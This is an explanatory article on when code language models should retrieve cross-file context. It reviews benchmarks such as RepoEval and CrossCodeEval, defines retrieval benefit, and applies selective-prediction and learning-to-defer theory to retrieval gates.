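# Selective retrieval for code language models: when a model should do without retrieved context, and how far its own judgement can be trusted

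## How code models use the rest of a repository

A code language model is a language model trained to write or complete program code. Programmers use such models through completion tools in their editors and through coding agents, programs in which a model edits files and runs commands to carry out a task. The code that a model has to continue usually belongs to a repository, the collection of files that makes up a software project, and uses functions and data types that other files define. A model that sees only the current file has to guess how they are defined.

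It is seldom possible to give the model the whole repository. A repository can run to hundreds of thousands of lines (Rafiei Oskooei, Ilci and colleagues, 2026, *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering*), and accuracy tends to fall as unrelated text piles up in the model's input. The usual remedy is retrieval, in which a search program picks out a few pieces of code from other files and adds them to the prompt, the text the model receives before it writes. This code is called cross-file context. Early systems retrieved for every request. Selective retrieval means deciding for each request whether to retrieve at all.

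### One completion request

Suppose a programmer is writing `orders.py` for an online shop and has stopped at the black bar:

```python
from money import to_cents

def order_total(order):
    total = 0
    for item in order.items:
        total += to_cents(▮
    return total
```

The helper `to_cents` lives in another file, `money.py`:

```python
def to_cents(amount, currency):
    return round(amount * 10 ** DECIMALS[currency])
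```

The programmer wants `item.price, order.currency)`. Nothing in `orders.py` shows that the helper needs a currency, so a model given only this file may well write `item.price)`, and the program will crash when it runs. If the prompt includes the helper's definition, `order.currency` is the natural second argument.

*Repoformer* (Wu, Ahmad and colleagues, 2024), a study of a code model trained to request retrieval, describes every such task by four things: the code before the gap (the left context), the code after it (the right context), the text that belongs in the gap (the reference) and the other files of the repository. Here the right context is the single line `return total`.

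Language models write from left to right, so an ordinary one cannot use the right context. Bavarian, Jun and colleagues removed this limit in *Efficient Training of Language Models to Fill in the Middle* (2022) by rearranging part of the training data. They split a document at random into a prefix, a middle and a suffix, moved the middle to the end, and put a special marker before each piece. The model still learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), but it has already read both sides when it reaches the middle. To fill a gap, the editor sends the prefix, the suffix and the marker that opens the middle, and the model writes until it produces an end marker. Rearranging half of the training documents did not harm ordinary left-to-right prediction in models of up to 6.9 billion parameters.

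Wu and colleagues found that the right context, the code after the gap being filled, greatly improves completions whether or not the prompt also includes cross-file context. A comparison that omits it therefore tests retrieval against a weak baseline.

### Finding code in other files

The standard pipeline goes back to *RepoCoder* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which slides a window over every file and stores the contents of each window as a chunk. For single-line completion, the window is 20 lines long and moves 10 lines at a time, so neighbouring chunks overlap. The last 20 lines before the gap are the query. A retriever scores every chunk by its similarity to the query, and up to ten of the best go into the prompt with their file paths. The most similar chunk goes last, directly above the unfinished code.

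*RepoBench* (Liu, Xu and McAuley, 2024) defines the retrieval step in general terms as returning the *k* snippets *S* with the highest *f*(*C*[−*m*:], *S*), where *C*[−*m*:] is the last *m* lines of the current file before the gap and *f* measures similarity. Retrievers differ mainly in their choice of *f*.

Sparse retrieval compares words. RepoCoder uses the Jaccard index, the number of distinct words that two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in both together:

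*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

Suppose the query is the unfinished line `total += to_cents(`. Ignoring punctuation, its words are *total* and *to_cents*. The definition `def to_cents(amount, currency):` contains *def*, *to_cents*, *amount* and *currency*, so the two lines share one of five distinct words and score 0.2. The line `total += shipping_fee`, from an unrelated file, shares one of only three distinct words with the query. It scores 0.33 and ranks above the definition, though it is useless here. Such accidents matter less in real chunks, which are longer, but the score still measures only resemblance. Resemblance works as well as it does because programmers repeat themselves. Zhang and colleagues observed that the most helpful snippets usually contain statements like the missing one, or sample calls of the same function, and that repositories with little duplicated code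 may gain little.

Dense retrieval tries to compare meaning. A second neural network, the encoder, turns each chunk into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the retriever picks the chunks whose embeddings point in nearly the same direction as the query's (a high cosine similarity). Two chunks can match this way without sharing any words.

Retrieving with embeddings has not always improved results. Zhang and colleagues got equivalent results from the Jaccard index and from embeddings made with UniXcoder, an encoder for code. In *CrossCodeEval*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2023) compared UniXcoder with an OpenAI embedding model and with BM25, a word-matching score that gives rare words more weight. When the 15.5-billion-parameter model StarCoder completed Python code, its completions matched the reference exactly 15.7% of the time with BM25, 15.9% with UniXcoder and 16.5% with the OpenAI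 embeddings. In C# the figures were 13.6%, 11.9% and 15.4%. In these results, the choice of encoder mattered at least as much as the decision to use one.

With both kinds of retriever, the query is the code before the gap, but the model needs help with the code inside it. Wu and colleagues therefore put the chunk that follows each match into the prompt, instead of the match itself. RepoCoder retrieves twice, adding the model's draft completion to the second query. For single-line completion with GPT-3.5-Turbo, exact matches rose from 40.6% without retrieval to 55.3% after one round and 56.8% after two.

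### Measuring a completion

Exact match is the strictest measure: 1 if the output is identical to the reference and 0 otherwise. Edit similarity gives partial credit. It counts the single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the output *Ŷ* into the reference *Y* (the Levenshtein distance, Lev) and scales by the longer of the two:

ES = 1 − Lev(*Ŷ*, *Y*) / max(|*Ŷ*|, |*Y*|)

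(The formula printed in *Repoformer* has the 1 inside the numerator, evidently a misprint.) The unit-test pass rate ignores spelling. It is the share of completions with which the program passes all the relevant tests, small programs that run the code and check its results. The measures can disagree even on the shop example:

| Completion | Exact match | Edit similarity | Does it work? |
|---|---|---|---|
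| `item.price, order.currency)` | 1 | 1.00 | yes |
| `item.price, currency=order.currency)` | 0 | 0.75 | yes |
| `item.price, currency)` | 0 | 0.78 | no, `currency` is undefined |
| `item.price)` | 0 | 0.41 | no, an argument is missing |

The third completion fails but has a higher edit similarity than the second, which works. Running tests avoids this problem, but tests are slow and many repositories have few of them, which is why much of the research relies on edit similarity.

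The log-likelihood of the reference requires no output at all. One feeds the reference to the model and adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to its tokens, each in the light of the prompt and the tokens before it:

log *p*(*Y* | prompt) = Σ log *p*(*yₜ* | prompt, *y*₁, …, *yₜ*₋₁)

Scoring by log-likelihood takes little compute and is sensitive, perhaps too sensitive. If retrieval raises the probability of the right argument from 5% to 30% while a wrong one stays at 50%, the log-likelihood improves, but a model that always picks the most likely token still makes the same mistake. The score can also miss changes in quality. Bavarian and colleagues found that changes to their training often left this kind of score almost unchanged while the quality of the generated code changed a good deal.

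### The benchmarks

Most of the evidence on selective retrieval for code comes from three collections of test cases. RepoEval, which Zhang and colleagues published with RepoCoder, is entirely in Python. It has 1,600 single lines, 1,600 calls to functions defined in the same repository, and a smaller set of whole function bodies with unit tests (373 by Zhang and colleagues' count, 455 in the version that Wu and colleagues used). Liu and colleagues note that StarCoder's training data includes RepoEval's repositories, so Repoformer, which is built on StarCoder models, may have been tested on code that its base models were trained on.

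CrossCodeEval has about 10,000 cases in Python, Java, TypeScript and C#. Ding and colleagues selected cases that generally need context from other files. They replaced each import from the same project with an empty class, used a code checker to find names that had become undefined, and put the gap at the first use of such a name. They then removed every case that a small StarCoder model could complete exactly from the current file.

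This makes CrossCodeEval a good test of retrievers, but a poor measure of how often an ordinary request needs one. Wu and colleagues therefore built CrossCodeLongEval by sampling 5,000 short chunks and 5,000 function bodies from the same pool of Python repositories without that filter.

### What retrieval costs

Code completions need to arrive while the programmer still wants them, and retrieval adds to the wait. Wu and colleagues found that in a moderately sized repository, sparse retrieval takes about as long as generating the completion with a 3-billion-parameter model. Dense retrieval over a large repository often takes more than 80% of the total time. A second round of retrieval adds the time for another search and another draft.

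Retrieved code also takes up room in the prompt. Wu and colleagues allowed 1,024 tokens for the left context, 512 for the right and 512, a quarter of the total, for cross-file context. RepoCoder used half the prompt for retrieved snippets. Newer models accept far longer prompts, but they still have to process every token, and irrelevant ones can mislead them.

### Agents that search for themselves

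Most coding agents now let the model direct the search, whereas in the pipeline above software retrieves the context for it. Rombaut's *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) examined the source code of 13 open-source agents. Eight of them, including OpenHands, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, gave the model general-purpose tools such as `grep`, which lists every line that matches a pattern, and let it choose the queries and interpret the results. Only one offered embedding search as a tool the model could call. *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?* (2026) describes how the model searches for a keyword, inspects the matches, revises its guess about where the relevant code is, and searches again. In the shop example, an agent might search for `def to_cents`, open `money.py` and then write the arguments. Claude Code, whose source Rombaut could not inspect, also searches files with tools during a task,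 according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*.

The code editor Cursor, long known for its embedding index, also moved from semantic search to `grep` in the summer of 2026. In reply to Alphayellowcat's forum question, *What do you think about Cursor removing the codebase indexing settings?*, Cursor's staff wrote that models had become so good with `grep` that semantic search no longer helped meaningfully. One user objected that `grep` needs a search term, which a question about a concept may not supply. The staff replied that the agent tries several candidate words in parallel.

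It is unclear whether this is the better way to search. Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues tested two designs on questions about whole repositories. An agent with an embedding index answered 65.2% correctly, against 46.2% for one that explored files with terminal-style commands. But the second agent delegated its exploration to a helper agent, and the largest share of its failures (41.8%) arose at the hand-off between the two. The result is therefore stronger evidence against delegating exploration in this way than against `grep`. In both designs, the model issued the queries.

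Self-directed search can be slow. In *Introducing SWE-grep and SWE-grep-mini*, Pan, Baronio and colleagues (2025) reported that agents in the coding products of their company, Cognition, often spent more than 60% of their first turn retrieving context, and that such searches commonly take 10 to 20 sequential steps. They also found that polluting an agent's context did more harm than leaving something out, because the agent can usually find a missing piece with a few more searches. A plain completion tool cannot run those extra searches.

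### The decision under study

*Context Engineering for Coding Agents* explains that the model, the human user or the agent software can decide when to fetch context. It notes that leaving the decision to the model allows unsupervised work but makes it uncertain whether the model will load the context when it should. The model can also search when there is nothing to gain. *Agent Retrieval Bench* (2026), which tests how well retrieval systems rank the files an agent needs to read next, includes cases with no correct file to find.

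In its simplest form, the decision is whether to search the repository or have the model write from the current file alone, given the code around a gap but not the reference. At `to_cents(` the system should search. Two lines earlier, at `total = `, the answer is `0` and a search would be wasted. A gate is the rule or model that makes this choice, usually by comparing a score with a threshold. The code model itself can provide such a score with the least extra computation, because it has to process the request anyway.

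## What it means for retrieved code to help

To judge a gate, one needs a standard for when a search was worth making. The natural standard is a comparison. The same model completes the same request twice, once with cross-file context in the prompt and once without, and one scores both outputs. The difference is the retrieval benefit:

*B*(*x*) = *q*(*M*(*x*, *R*(*x*))) − *q*(*M*(*x*))

Here *x* is the request, *M* is the model, *R*(*x*) is the code the retriever returns for *x*, and *q* is the quality measure. Retrieval helps when *B* is positive and harms when *B* is negative. In the shop example, suppose the model writes `item.price)` without retrieval and `item.price, order.currency)` when it is given the helper's definition. The benefit *B* is then 1 by exact match and 0.59 by edit similarity. At `total = `, *B* is zero however good the retrieved code is.

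Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, use the same formula for question answering, subtracting a model's accuracy without a passage from its accuracy with it. They score each passage separately, but a gate accepts or refuses everything the retriever would add to the prompt, so its decision should depend on the combined effect.

Computing the benefit requires a reference solution or a set of tests. A completion tool has neither when the request arrives, so a gate can only predict the benefit. The measured benefit also varies by chance, because many systems pick each token partly at random. *In Line with Context* (2026), a study of repository-level code generation, avoided test-based scores partly because they fluctuated considerably from run to run. Suppose a model passes the tests half the time, with or without retrieval. The true benefit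 is zero, but a single pair of runs will show a gain in a quarter of cases and a loss in another quarter. With random sampling, *q* should therefore be an average over many runs.

### The same 455 functions, completed twice

Wu and colleagues made this comparison on RepoEval's 455 function bodies, with unit tests as the measure. They removed most of the randomness by having the models always take the most likely token. Retrieval changed the result for only a minority of functions. For StarCoder 16B, 53 completions went from failing to passing, 16 went from passing to failing, and 386 stayed as they were. The pass rates that Wu and colleagues report fix the remaining numbers:

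| | StarCoder 16B | StarCoderBase 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Passes either way | 142 | 85 |
| Passes only with retrieval | 53 | 32 |
| Passes only without retrieval | 16 | 16 |
| Fails either way | 244 | 322 |
| **Total passes, never retrieving** | 158 (34.7%) | 101 (22.2%) |
| **Total passes, always retrieving** | 195 (42.9%) | 117 (25.7%) |
| **Total passes, perfect gate** | 211 (46.4%) | 133 (29.2%) |

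A perfect gate would retrieve for only the 53 of 455 functions that need it. It would keep the 158 completions that pass without retrieval and add 53, for a total of 211, the most that any gate choosing between these two sets of outputs can reach. That is only 16 more completions than always retrieving, or 3.5 percentage points, but the gate would retrieve for just 12% of requests. For StarCoderBase 1B, a perfect gate would also gain 3.5 points over always retrieving, and only 7% of requests would need retrieval.

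On any pass-or-fail measure, a perfect gate beats always retrieving by the share of requests that retrieval harms, and beats never retrieving by the share that retrieval helps. On these functions, a gate can avoid many searches, but it can improve the code only a little and can easily make it worse. For example, a gate for StarCoder 16B that avoided all 16 harmful searches but missed 17 of the 53 helpful ones would do worse than retrieving every time.

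Averages can hide much of this. For CodeGen-Mono 16B, another model in the comparison, retrieval corrected 25 completions and broke 23. Always retrieving therefore gave a net gain of only two, while a perfect gate, which would retrieve only when it helped, would have gained 25.

These ceilings are rough estimates. The 3.5-point figure is based on 16 functions, and sampling error alone could put the true value anywhere from about 2 to 6 points. RepoEval takes its function tasks from very small repositories, to make the tests easy to run. Cross-file context was also limited to 512 tokens, which is less than one full 50-line chunk at the benchmark's average of about 12.5 tokens per line. With a larger limit, retrieval might have helped or harmed more functions.

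### What the benefit depends on

Whether retrieved code helps can depend on every part of the formula: the request, the model, the retriever and the quality measure. It can also depend on the rest of the prompt.

The two StarCoder models received the same requests and the same retrieved code, but retrieval rescued 53 completions for the larger model and 32 for the smaller. It therefore helped the larger model but not the smaller on at least 21 functions. Zhang, Bi and colleagues found similar differences in question answering. The same 20 retrieved passages raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B on questions from Google searches from 24.7% to 58.4%, and that of Llama 3.1 8B from 36.2% to 58.1%. They then collected, for each model, the passages that individually turned its wrong answers into right ones. Every model did best with its own collection. Some of this advantage was built in, because they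 had chosen each collection by its effect on that model's answers, but passages that were useful regardless of the model would have carried over better. *XREPOTEST* (2026), a benchmark for writing unit tests in several programming languages, also found that the effect of retrieval varied between models and between languages.

The benefit of retrieval also depends on how a system divides the repository into chunks. *How Does Chunking Affect Retrieval-Augmented Code Completion?* (Wu, Jahangirova and colleagues, 2026), by a different group from Repoformer's, compared four ways of dividing files, across four retrievers and five models of 6 to 9 billion parameters. On RepoEval's function-call tasks, the models matched the reference exactly 34.1% of the time without retrieval. Retrieval raised this to 42.3% with chunks that each held one function and to 46.2% with overlapping windows of lines,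 average gains of about 8 and 12 points. The choice of retriever made a difference of at most 1.1 points on RepoEval.

Averages are again a poor guide to single requests. In *CARET*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) gave the small model DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B context from two kinds of search, one that follows data flow to the relevant definitions and one that matches words. With each kind, the model solved tasks that it failed with the other, and which kind was better overall depended on the benchmark. Picking the better context for each task in hindsight raised exact match by up to 6 points over the better single method. Part of that gain may be luck, since the model sampled its completions at random and hindsight favours whichever context had the luckier draw. Still, when one search doesn't help with a request, another may.

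The effect of retrieved code also depends on what else is in the prompt. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *What to Retrieve for Effective Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation?*, asked GPT-4o mini to write whole functions from a description and measured how often the first attempt passed all tests. On the benchmark RepoExec, adding similar code from the repository to the description alone barely changed the pass rate (16.6% without, 16.9% with). When the prompt already held the preceding code from the current file, adding similar code lowered the pass rate from 29.0% to 22.5%, a harm that an experiment without the current file would have missed.

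Other combinations may help more than their parts would suggest. Sah, Zhang and Lian (2026), in *Beyond "What to Retrieve"*, tried all eight combinations of three kinds of retrieved material. With GPT-4o mini, similar code and other repository code together added 33 points more than their separate effects would suggest. That result comes from ten tasks and deserves little weight by itself, but *RepoShapley* (2026), a study of filtering retrieved snippets, also reports that a snippet may be useful only alongside others. Yusuf and Caumartin (2025), in *Beyond More Context*, found that both the amount and the order of context can significantly change completion results.

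The same outputs can support different conclusions about retrieval, depending on the quality measure. On the 455 functions, always retrieving raised average edit similarity about equally for StarCoderBase 1B (8.0 points) and StarCoder 16B (7.4 points). On unit tests, however, the larger model gained 8.1 points and the smaller one 3.5. Much of the smaller model's gain in edit similarity evidently came from code that looked more like the reference but still did not work. On CrossCodeEval's C# tasks, retrieval moved two of StarCoderBase 1B's scores in opposite directions, though both changes were tiny. Edit similarity fell from 79.3 to 79.0, while the identifier score, which compares the names used in the output with those in the reference, rose from 66.4 to 66.8.

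How benefit is measured matters when training a gate, because the training labels record whether retrieval helped. When Wu and colleagues labelled Repoformer's training data by edit similarity, retrieval improved 35% of StarCoderBase 1B's function completions. Measured by unit tests on RepoEval, it improved 7% of the same model's completions. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the functions differ and half of the training queries included the reference itself, which makes retrieval unrealistically good. But the gap is wide enough to suggest that a gate trained on edit-similarity labels will trigger many searches that don't fix the code.

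### Relevance, similarity and not knowing

Retrieved code can be relevant without helping the model, though relevance is the oldest substitute for benefit, which is harder to observe. According to *Beyond Relevance* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), William Cooper distinguished relevance from usefulness as early as 1971. Relevant information concerns the subject of a query, while useful information helps the person who asked. For example, if `orders.py` already contained the call `to_cents(order.shipping, order.currency)`, the definition of `to_cents` would be just as relevant to the next call but would probably add nothing.

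*Is Relevance Propagated from Retriever to Generator in RAG?* (2025) tested text passages and found only a small positive correlation between the relevance of the context and its usefulness to the model. The correlation shrank as the context grew. Zhang, Bi and colleagues found that, on two of their datasets, only about half of the passages that people had marked as good evidence improved a given model's answer. Many of the others presumably didn't help because the model already knew the answer.

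Similarity is an even weaker sign that retrieved code will help. Gu and colleagues used the correct solution as the query, which no real system could do, and retrieved the five closest matches in the repository, yet this similar code lowered the pass rate. Adding the repository functions that the correct solution calls to the current file raised the pass rate from 29.0% to 37.8%, but also adding the similar code brought it back down to 29.9%. Gu and colleagues suggest that a repository often contains a close match for a few missing lines but seldom for a whole function, and that a near miss misleads the model. Similarity may therefore be a better guide for completing lines than for writing functions.

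The most important mistake for a self-assessing model to avoid is treating a lack of knowledge as a need for retrieval. StarCoder 16B failed on 297 of the 455 functions without retrieval, and succeeded on 53 of those (18%) with it. StarCoderBase 1B failed on 354 without retrieval, and succeeded on 9% of those with it. Failure alone is thus weak evidence that a search will help. According to Zhang, Bi and colleagues, retrieval helps only when the model lacks the knowledge, the passage contains it, and the model can use it. A model that judges only its own knowledge is checking just the first of these conditions.

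Still, accurately predicting a model's failures would help a lot. With a pass-or-fail measure, retrieval can harm only completions that would have passed without it. A gate that searched exactly when StarCoder 16B was going to fail would therefore reach the full 46.4%, although it would make 297 searches when only 53 are needed. Edit similarity gives no such guarantee, because retrieved code can make a bad completion worse.

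### When the retrieved code is out of date

Retrieved code can be relevant, similar and exactly what the model lacks, and still be wrong. Suppose `to_cents` gained a `currency` parameter this morning, but the search index still holds yesterday's version, `def to_cents(amount):`. The model then has what looks like good evidence for completing the call with `item.price)`, which leaves out the currency.

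Weng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Hurts Code Completion*, tested this situation with 17 helper functions from five Python libraries. Each helper's signature, the list of arguments it takes, had changed between one saved version of the library and the next. The models had to complete a small function that calls the helper. In five conditions, the prompt contained the current version of the helper, the outdated version, neither, or both in either order, and nothing in it revealed which version was current. The results for the first three conditions, out of 17, were:

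| Helper code in the prompt | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B: correct | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B: outdated call | GPT-4.1 mini: correct | GPT-4.1 mini: outdated call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current version | 17 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| Outdated version | 0 | 15 | 1 | 13 |
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Of the 28 outdated calls, 22 left out a newly required argument, as in the shop example, and five kept an argument that the helper no longer takes. With both versions in the prompt, outdated calls fell to 4 of 17 for Qwen and 5 of 17 for GPT-4.1 mini, whichever version came first.

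These results show less harm under the definition of retrieval benefit than the study's title suggests, because the definition compares retrieval with no retrieval, and the models almost always failed without it. With the outdated snippets, Qwen lost one correct completion and GPT-4.1 mini lost none. Qwen's loss was `Session.get`, a well-known function from the web library requests, which it called correctly without help and incorrectly after seeing the old version. Edit similarity might even show an improvement, since an outdated call has the right name and most of the right arguments. Apart from the `Session.get` case, the snippets did harm only if a plausible wrong call counts as worse than an output that matches neither version. There is a good case for counting it as worse, because a programmer is more likely to accept it.

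The study also has limits. It covers only seventeen cases, all from mature Python libraries. Weng and colleagues chose the snippets themselves, so the results show how outdated code in the prompt affects the output, but not how often a real retriever would put it there. They checked the outputs by matching patterns in the text, which can miss a correct call written in an unusual way. They also kept only helpers that Qwen could call correctly from the current version, so its 17 out of 17 in the first row is a result of that selection. The zeros in the last row are partly due to the study's design. In the paper's worked example, neither the file nor the task names the helper, so a model without retrieval could hardly have called either version.

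One consequence for selective retrieval does not depend on the exact numbers. A gate that decides before retrieval has only the current file to go on, and that file is the same whether the index holds the new version of the helper or the old one. The gate must make the same decision in both cases, though a search is valuable in one and worthless or harmful in the other. The best it can do is estimate the average benefit over whatever the retriever might return. Take Qwen's figures at face value: a current snippet adds 16 correct completions in 17 requests, and an outdated one removes one. If a share *s* of the snippets is outdated, the average benefit is

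(16(1 − *s*) − *s*) / 17 = (16 − 17*s*) / 17,

which stays positive until 94% of the snippets are out of date. A gate that maximises correct completions should therefore search every time, and it will be wrong every time the snippet is old. Better self-assessment cannot remove this error, because the current file does not contain the missing information. The system has to check the snippet itself, or the age of the index. Weng and colleagues suggest labelling snippets with the version they come from and rebuilding the index when the repository changes, but they did not test either measure.

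## Declining to answer and declining to retrieve

A gate has to predict the benefit of retrieval before anyone can measure it. The closest established theory is selective prediction, which deals with whether a model should answer at all and explains what a confidence score can and cannot do. Much of it carries over to retrieval, but the popular shortcut of searching whenever the model is unsure depends on an assumption that is not part of the theory.

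### Chow's rule

Suppose a completion tool can either show the model's suggestion or show nothing. Let *p* be the probability that the suggestion is right, given everything the tool can see. A right suggestion costs nothing, a wrong one costs 1, and showing nothing costs *c*, a number between 0 and 1. Showing the suggestion then has an expected cost of 1 − *p*, so the tool should stay silent when

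1 − *p* > *c*, or equivalently *p* < 1 − *c*.

The total loss over many requests is the sum of the losses on each one, so choosing the option with the smaller loss each time also minimises the total. This is Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow, who published on the problem in 1957 and 1970. If a wrong suggestion wastes ten seconds of the programmer's time and a missing one wastes four, *c* is 0.4, and the tool should show only suggestions that are at least 60% likely to be right.

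Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, also showed that the error rate can be calculated from how the rejection rate changes as the required probability rises. Suppose that raising the required probability from 60% to 61% makes the tool withhold another 2% of its suggestions. Each withheld suggestion was about 40% likely to be wrong, so the share of requests that end in a wrong suggestion falls by about 0.8 percentage points. Adding up these reductions from a given required probability to 100% gives the error rate at that probability without checking any answers, provided that the tool's probabilities are correct.

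The standard measures come from El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*. They describe a selective classifier as a pair (*f*, *g*), where *f* produces an answer and *g*(*x*) is 1 if the system gives that answer and 0 if it withholds it. With a loss *ℓ* of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one,

coverage = E[*g*(*x*)]

selective risk = E[*ℓ*(*f*(*x*), *y*) · *g*(*x*)] / coverage

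If a tool shows 80 of 100 suggestions and 8 of those shown are wrong, its coverage is 80% and its selective risk is 10%. The two numbers have to be read together, because a tool can avoid all errors by showing nothing. Researchers therefore plot a risk-coverage curve, which shows how both change as the threshold for showing a suggestion moves.

The best possible curve depends on how often the model is right. A perfect confidence score would rank every correct answer above every wrong one, so a model that answers a share *a* of requests correctly could reach a coverage of *a* with no errors. At any higher coverage *k*, the risk would be at least 1 − *a*/*k*. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, measure real systems against this bound. StarCoder 16B completed 34.7% of RepoEval's functions correctly without retrieval, so at 50% coverage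 at least 31% of its answers would be wrong, however good the confidence score.

One can also set a limit on the selective risk and look for the highest coverage within it, instead of specifying costs. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) contrasts the two formulations. Geifman and El-Yaniv used a risk limit in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) because costs are often hard to specify, for instance when a car's autopilot hands control back to the driver.

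### Ranking and calibration

When a threshold decides which answers to give, only the order of the confidence scores matters. Squaring every score and lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.64 lets exactly the same answers through. Geifman and El-Yaniv compared two confidence scores for the same image classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. At 60% coverage, where the classifier answers only for the 60% of images with the highest scores, the error rate was about 10% when the score was the classifier's highest class probability. It was more than 20% when the score was based on how much the output varied as parts of the network were randomly switched off. The classifier and coverage were the same, so the difference came entirely from how the scores ranked the images.

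A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the suggestions it rates at 70% are right. A model that is right on 70% of requests and reports 70% every time is perfectly calibrated, but its scores cannot rank right answers above wrong ones. Rabanser and Papernot define ranking error as the accuracy a system loses by accepting the wrong cases. They found that recalibrating scores without changing their order does little to reduce it.

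In *Know Before You Fetch*, Dong, Qin and Shah (2026) studied retrieval gates for question answering that use the probability a model gives to its own answer. Making this score much better calibrated changed none of the gate's decisions in the 50 combinations they checked, because they chose the threshold from labelled examples each time.

A threshold fixed in advance needs good calibration as well as good ranking. In the example with *c* = 0.4, suggestions rated at 60% must be right 60% of the time. If suggestions rated at 80% are right only half the time, the tool will still show them, with an expected loss of 0.5 instead of the 0.4 for staying silent. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of data. Uneven miscalibration also spoils the ranking, as Kamath,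 Jia and Liang (2020) point out in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*. If a model is overconfident only about unfamiliar questions, its wrong answers to those can rank above its right answers to familiar ones.

Tuning a threshold on labelled examples can make up for poor calibration. In *Beyond Self-Knowledge*, Sah, Zhang and Lian (2026) asked three commercial models to answer questions and state their confidence, and retrieved text when the confidence fell below a threshold. GPT-5.5 stated an average confidence of 85%, but only 36% of its answers matched the reference exactly. The threshold that did best on the tuning data was 100%, so the system retrieved text unless the model stated complete confidence. This corrected for the overconfidence but made retrieval barely selective, since the system retrieved text for at least 95.8% of the questions in every set.

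### Passing the case to someone else

Chow's rule assigns the same penalty to every rejected case. But someone else usually has to decide those cases, and that person is better at some than at others. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a skin cancer screening model that is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment. Under Chow's rule, the model would pass these cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the model should decide despite its uncertainty. Madras and colleagues called this problem learning to defer, and proved that it reduces to ordinary rejection when the person who takes over has the same expected loss on every case.

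Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derived the best rule for answers that are simply right or wrong. If the model is right with probability *p*(*x*) and the expert with probability *e*(*x*), the system should defer when *e*(*x*) is at least *p*(*x*). Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, studied systems in which a cheap model passes cases to an expensive one. With a price *c* for using the expensive model, the best rule is to defer when

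*e*(*x*) − *p*(*x*) > *c*.

A rule based only on the cheap model's confidence does not account for *e*(*x*). Jitkrittum and colleagues proved that such a rule still makes the best possible trade-offs if *p* ranks the cases in the same order as *p* − *e*, for example when the expensive model is equally reliable on every case. The rule can fail when the expensive model is good at some kinds of case and poor at others. It also calls the expensive model needlessly on cases where the right answer is partly random, because the cheap model is unsure about them and the expensive one can do no better.

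A trained deferral rule can also be poorly calibrated. Mozannar and Sontag give the model an extra output for deferring to an expert. After ideal training, this output has the value *s* = *e*/(1 + *e*), where *e* is the expert's chance of being right, so *e* = *s*/(1 − *s*). A real network may produce an *s* above one half, which would put the expert's chance of being right above 100%. *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (2022) investigated these invalid estimates. Cao, Mozannar and colleagues (2023), in *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer*, traced them to the symmetry of the training objective and proposed an asymmetric one. An invalid probability does no harm if the system only has to pick whichever of the model and the expert is more likely to be right, but when deferring carries a penalty, the size of the difference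 matters too.

### The rule for retrieval

Retrieval fits this scheme if the "expert" is the same code model with more context. Mozannar and Sontag allow the expert to see information that the model lacks, and here that information is the code in the other files. Let *c* be the cost of a search, in the same units as the quality of a completion. Retrieving yields an expected quality of E[*q*(*M*(*x*, *R*(*x*)))] minus *c*, and not retrieving yields E[*q*(*M*(*x*))]. The system should therefore retrieve when

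E[*B*(*x*) | what the gate can see] > *c*,

where *B* is the retrieval benefit. Sah and colleagues state the same rule. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) expresses it in terms of uncertainty: retrieval is useful only when it removes more uncertainty than it adds.

When completions are simply right or wrong, the expected benefit has three ingredients. Let *u* be the probability that the completion is wrong without retrieval, *f* the probability that retrieval fixes it if it is wrong, and *b* the probability that retrieval breaks it if it is right. Then

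E[*B*] = *uf* − (1 − *u*)*b*.

The model's confidence is an estimate of *u* alone. If *f* and *b* were the same for every request, this would be enough, because the benefit would rise steadily with *u*. The system should then retrieve when

*u* > (*b* + *c*) / (*b* + *f*).

For StarCoder 16B on RepoEval's 455 functions, retrieval fixed 53 of 297 failures (*f* = 18%) and broke 16 of 158 working completions (*b* = 10%). If those rates applied to every function and searching had no other drawback, retrieval would be worthwhile whenever the chance of failure without it exceeded 36%. If each search also counted as a loss equal to 5% of a working completion's value, the threshold would rise to 54%.

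Producing the score can also be slow. Dong and colleagues measured the model's confidence by first having it answer each question without retrieval, which took nearly as long as answering with one retrieved passage. A gate would have had to skip retrieval for 73% to 96% of questions, depending on the setting, before it saved any time over always reading one passage.

### "The model is unsure, so it should retrieve"

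Spelled out, the usual argument for searching when confidence is low runs as follows:

1. The model has low confidence in its completion.
2. A completion with low confidence is probably wrong.
3. If the completion is probably wrong, retrieval will probably fix it.
4. Fixing it is worth more than the search costs.
5. The system should therefore retrieve.

Even if low confidence reliably signals errors and searches take little time or compute, a probable error does not mean that retrieval will probably fix it, as the low fix rate for StarCoder 16B shows. Some gaps have no single right answer. For example, a model may be unsure how the programmer will word an error message, and no search can settle that.

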